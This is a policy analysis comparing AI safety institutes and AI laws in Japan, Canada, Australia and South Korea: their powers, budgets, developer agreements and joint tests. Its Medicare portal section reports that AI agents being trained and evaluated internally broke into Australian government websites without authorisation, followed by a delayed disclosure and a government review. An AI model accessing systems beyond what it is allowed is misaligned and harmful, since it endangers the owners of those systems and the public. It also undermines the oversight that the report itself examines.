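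If many fraudsters used a company's voice-cloning service to ring pensioners and pretend to be their grandchildren, officials could ask the company how it checks its users, study the frauds and advise it to add a warning tone to cloned speech. If the company did nothing, officials could criticise it publicly or turn to another law, such as the criminal law on fraud, but the promotion act would give them no further powers.

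The government tried this approach early on, in January 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, were making sexualised images of real people without their consent. The Cabinet Office asked X, the platform Grok runs on, to improve its safeguards, and the minister for AI strategy said legal measures were possible if it did not. X tightened Grok's limits that month, but other governments were also threatening it, some with real penalties, so it is unclear how much Japan's request contributed.

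Japan's safety institute has mostly worked on methods. In 2024 it published guides to evaluating AI safety and to red-teaming. It initially said it would not do its own research and development, but within a year it was helping Singapore lead the network's tests in ten languages. That change came before the promotion act, so the act cannot have caused it. The government's first national AI plan, adopted in December 2025, called for a stronger institute. The first full year with the act, the plan and the institute all in place was 2026.

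Japan also joined the Paris Call in November 2026, but the call's commitment to comply with national safety standards adds little in Japan, because developers can ignore the government's advice without penalty.

### Canada: an institute that outlived its bill

Canada planned both a law and an institute. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of high-impact systems, and let a minister order them to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm. For the worst offences, a company could have faced a fine of C$25 million or 5% of its worldwide revenue, whichever was higher.

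Ministers launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024. Less than eight weeks later, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament's session ended. Every unfinished government bill lapsed, including the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The institute survived because it did not depend on the act. It is part of the industry department and funds outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation.

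Mark Carney's government, which took office in March 2025, chose not to bring the act back in its old form. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted to focus more on helping businesses adopt AI. Instead of the act, Canada has a voluntary code for generative AI from 2023, general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection, and a growing number of international agreements. On 5 March 2026, for example, Canada's industry department and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources agreed that their institutes would cooperate, under the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026).

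None of these arrangements requires a developer to give the institute access to a model. The bill might not have done so either. It was written more than two years before the institute opened, and it assigned enforcement to a minister and a new commissioner. If it had passed, Canada would probably have had a regulator and a separate testing body, and would still have had to decide how the regulator could use the testing body's results.

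The Canadian institute's best-documented contribution is its work on methods. Its reviewers found several of the more unusual faults in the network's joint tests, and Canada's industry department has published advice on what information evaluators should share with each other. This work required skilled people who could read Cantonese and Farsi, and a law would not have helped.

### Australia: an institute instead of guardrails

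In 2024 the Australian government was considering mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties for companies that develop or use AI in high-risk settings. It also announced an advisory body that was expected to help design them. On 25 November 2025 it announced a safety institute, which replaced the advisory body, according to Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget*. The national AI plan followed a week later and relied mainly on existing laws.

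The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a ministerial briefing released under freedom of information law, describes the planned institute as a branch of one of the department's divisions, with four teams. One watches for emerging risks, one tests models, one advises agencies and regulators, and one tracks what those regulators do about the risks it reports. The briefing says the institute "has no statutory powers" and is not an enforcement body.

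The last team's job is unusual and potentially useful. If the institute tells the consumer regulator that shopping agents are hiding fees, the team is supposed to check three months later whether the regulator acted. But if the regulator had done nothing, it would not have to explain why to the institute, which is a branch of the industry department.

The budget gave the institute A$3.5 million in its first financial year, which leaves about A$8.8 million for each of the next three. If a specialist costs A$300,000 a year in salary and overheads, A$8.8 million would pay for 29 people across the four teams, with nothing left for computing. In the Senate, the independent David Pocock asked why Australia was spending so much less than Britain and Canada. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, answered that the institute would grow stronger over time and would advise rather than regulate.

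Australia's institute also started slowly. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected it to be able to test frontier models in-house by 30 April 2026. On 25 May, the department's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), which covers an agreement with Britain's institute, still described the Australian institute as "currently being established".

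The government had meanwhile begun to sign agreements with developers. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026), dated 1 April, promises "technical exchanges and collaborations" with the safety institute but says it isn't intended to have legal effect. Anthropic (2026) described the deal more broadly, saying it would share findings about its models' capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations, much as it did with the American, British and Japanese institutes. Neither text commits Anthropic to giving the institute access to a model before its release. The government signed a similar memorandum with Microsoft on 23 April.

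### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI's models got into Australian government websites without permission while the company was training and evaluating them internally. One of the sites was a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The models did not reach anyone's medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The government did not learn of the breach for almost three months, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 23 September.

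Five days later, OpenAI published *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), in which it apologised for the breach and its handling of it, described new safeguards and offered to help Australia strengthen its cyber defences.

The government ordered a review, which the prime minister's department published in November. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found that OpenAI had been constructive once it came forward, but that the timing and method of its first disclosure were inadequate. The company had told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. Officials had good procedures for malicious hacking, but they were unsure whether a model's unplanned break-in was something new, so nobody considered the wider policy questions early on.

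The review recommended closer cooperation with developers, including staff exchanges, and asked the government to consider compulsory reporting of incidents within a fixed time. It argued that companies already have strong commercial reasons to move fast, and that regulation should give them equally strong reasons to be safe. It also recommended that Australia encourage frontier developers to do research there, to "maximise leverage". This is sensible, because a company with an Australian laboratory would be easier to regulate.

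On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations and went further, announcing that Australia would set up an AI safety regulator with the power to impose large fines (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). Developers would have to build security into every stage of their work, report serious incidents quickly, publish safety plans and let outside experts test their models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported that the rules would cover every frontier AI company operating in the country. The review had also suggested criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

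Less than a year after the Australian government chose an institute instead of guardrails, it promised guardrails as well. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the institute would do the independent testing. If the new law follows that plan, the testers and the regulator will be separate, as British MPs recommended for the UK.

The institute's budget predates this plan. Ministers designed the institute to monitor, advise and do some testing, and having to evaluate every frontier model sold in Australia would be a much bigger job. The government could accept British or American results for most models and spend its own money on Australian concerns. But those results may not exist or be public, and the British testers lost early access to some models that autumn.

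Under the promised law, compulsory testing before release would not have prevented the June breach, because the models got out during internal work. A reporting deadline would have helped, but only once the company noticed the breach. If agents break into a website on 10 June and the developer discovers this on 1 August, the developer has until 4 August to report it under a 72-hour rule, nearly eight weeks after the break-in. The duty to secure models during development is the most relevant to the breach, but it will be difficult for an Australian regulator to inspect that work in California.

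### Did the pair with laws do better?

There is too little evidence to tell whether a law helps an institute get access to companies' models. The joint tests relied heavily on models that anyone could download, and there is no clear public case of any of the four institutes examining a leading company's model before release. Japan and Australia have arrangements with Anthropic, although Japan's law contains no penalties and Australia had no AI law. Anthropic's comparison of these arrangements did not mention South Korea, where the strongest of the four countries' laws was already in force. This is weak evidence against the idea that a law improves access, because a company's choice of partners may depend more on where it is opening an office.

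None of the four countries had given its institute the legal power to demand a model for testing. South Korea's ministry can demand documents when it suspects a breach, but the institute cannot demand a model to check for one. We can therefore learn little from comparing the four about what would happen if a country gave its testers that power. Australia may be the first of them to do so.

South Korea and Japan, which have AI laws, have not clearly published more than Canada and Australia, which do not. All four took part in the second and third joint exercises run by the international network of AI safety institutes. Japan's institute has published guides and Canada's has published advice to evaluators, and neither needed a statute to do so. South Korea's act requires developers to submit risk assessments to the ministry, but the public cannot read them.

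Australia's institute may find it harder to speak freely. When Ayres announced the institute, he promised that it would publish research and operate openly, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2025). But the department's February briefing made the National AI Centre, which encourages businesses to adopt AI, the main channel for passing the institute's findings to industry and the public. The centre might be slow to pass on findings that could discourage adoption, such as chatbots leaking the details of small firms' customers. There is no evidence that this has happened, and the institute lists the joint test reports on its own website.

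The clearest case of a company changing its behaviour comes from Australia, and neither an AI law nor the institute seems to have caused it. OpenAI apologised and promised better safeguards after the prime minister had complained to its chief executive and publicly disclosed the breach. Publicity worked well in a scandal involving the health system, but it would have done little about a flaw that testers had found quietly and that had not yet embarrassed anyone. South Korea's law has not been properly tested because its fines are suspended, and the employers' campaign to keep them suspended suggests that at least some companies expect the fines to matter.

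South Korea provides the best evidence on political change. The National Assembly passed the act 12 days after impeaching President Yoon Suk Yeol, and a president from the opposing party took office the following June. The act still came into force on schedule, and the institute kept working. The law probably helped, because repealing it would have required a vote. But Canada's institute, which has no statute of its own, outlasted both a prime minister and the bill that was supposed to accompany it. Japan's has worked under three prime ministers, all from the same party.

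Australia's institute has not yet faced a change of government. Australian ministers have changed their minds about binding rules twice in about two years, and the institute's job changed each time. Because it is a branch of a department, it could lose that job again through an internal memo, unless the promised law names it as the tester.
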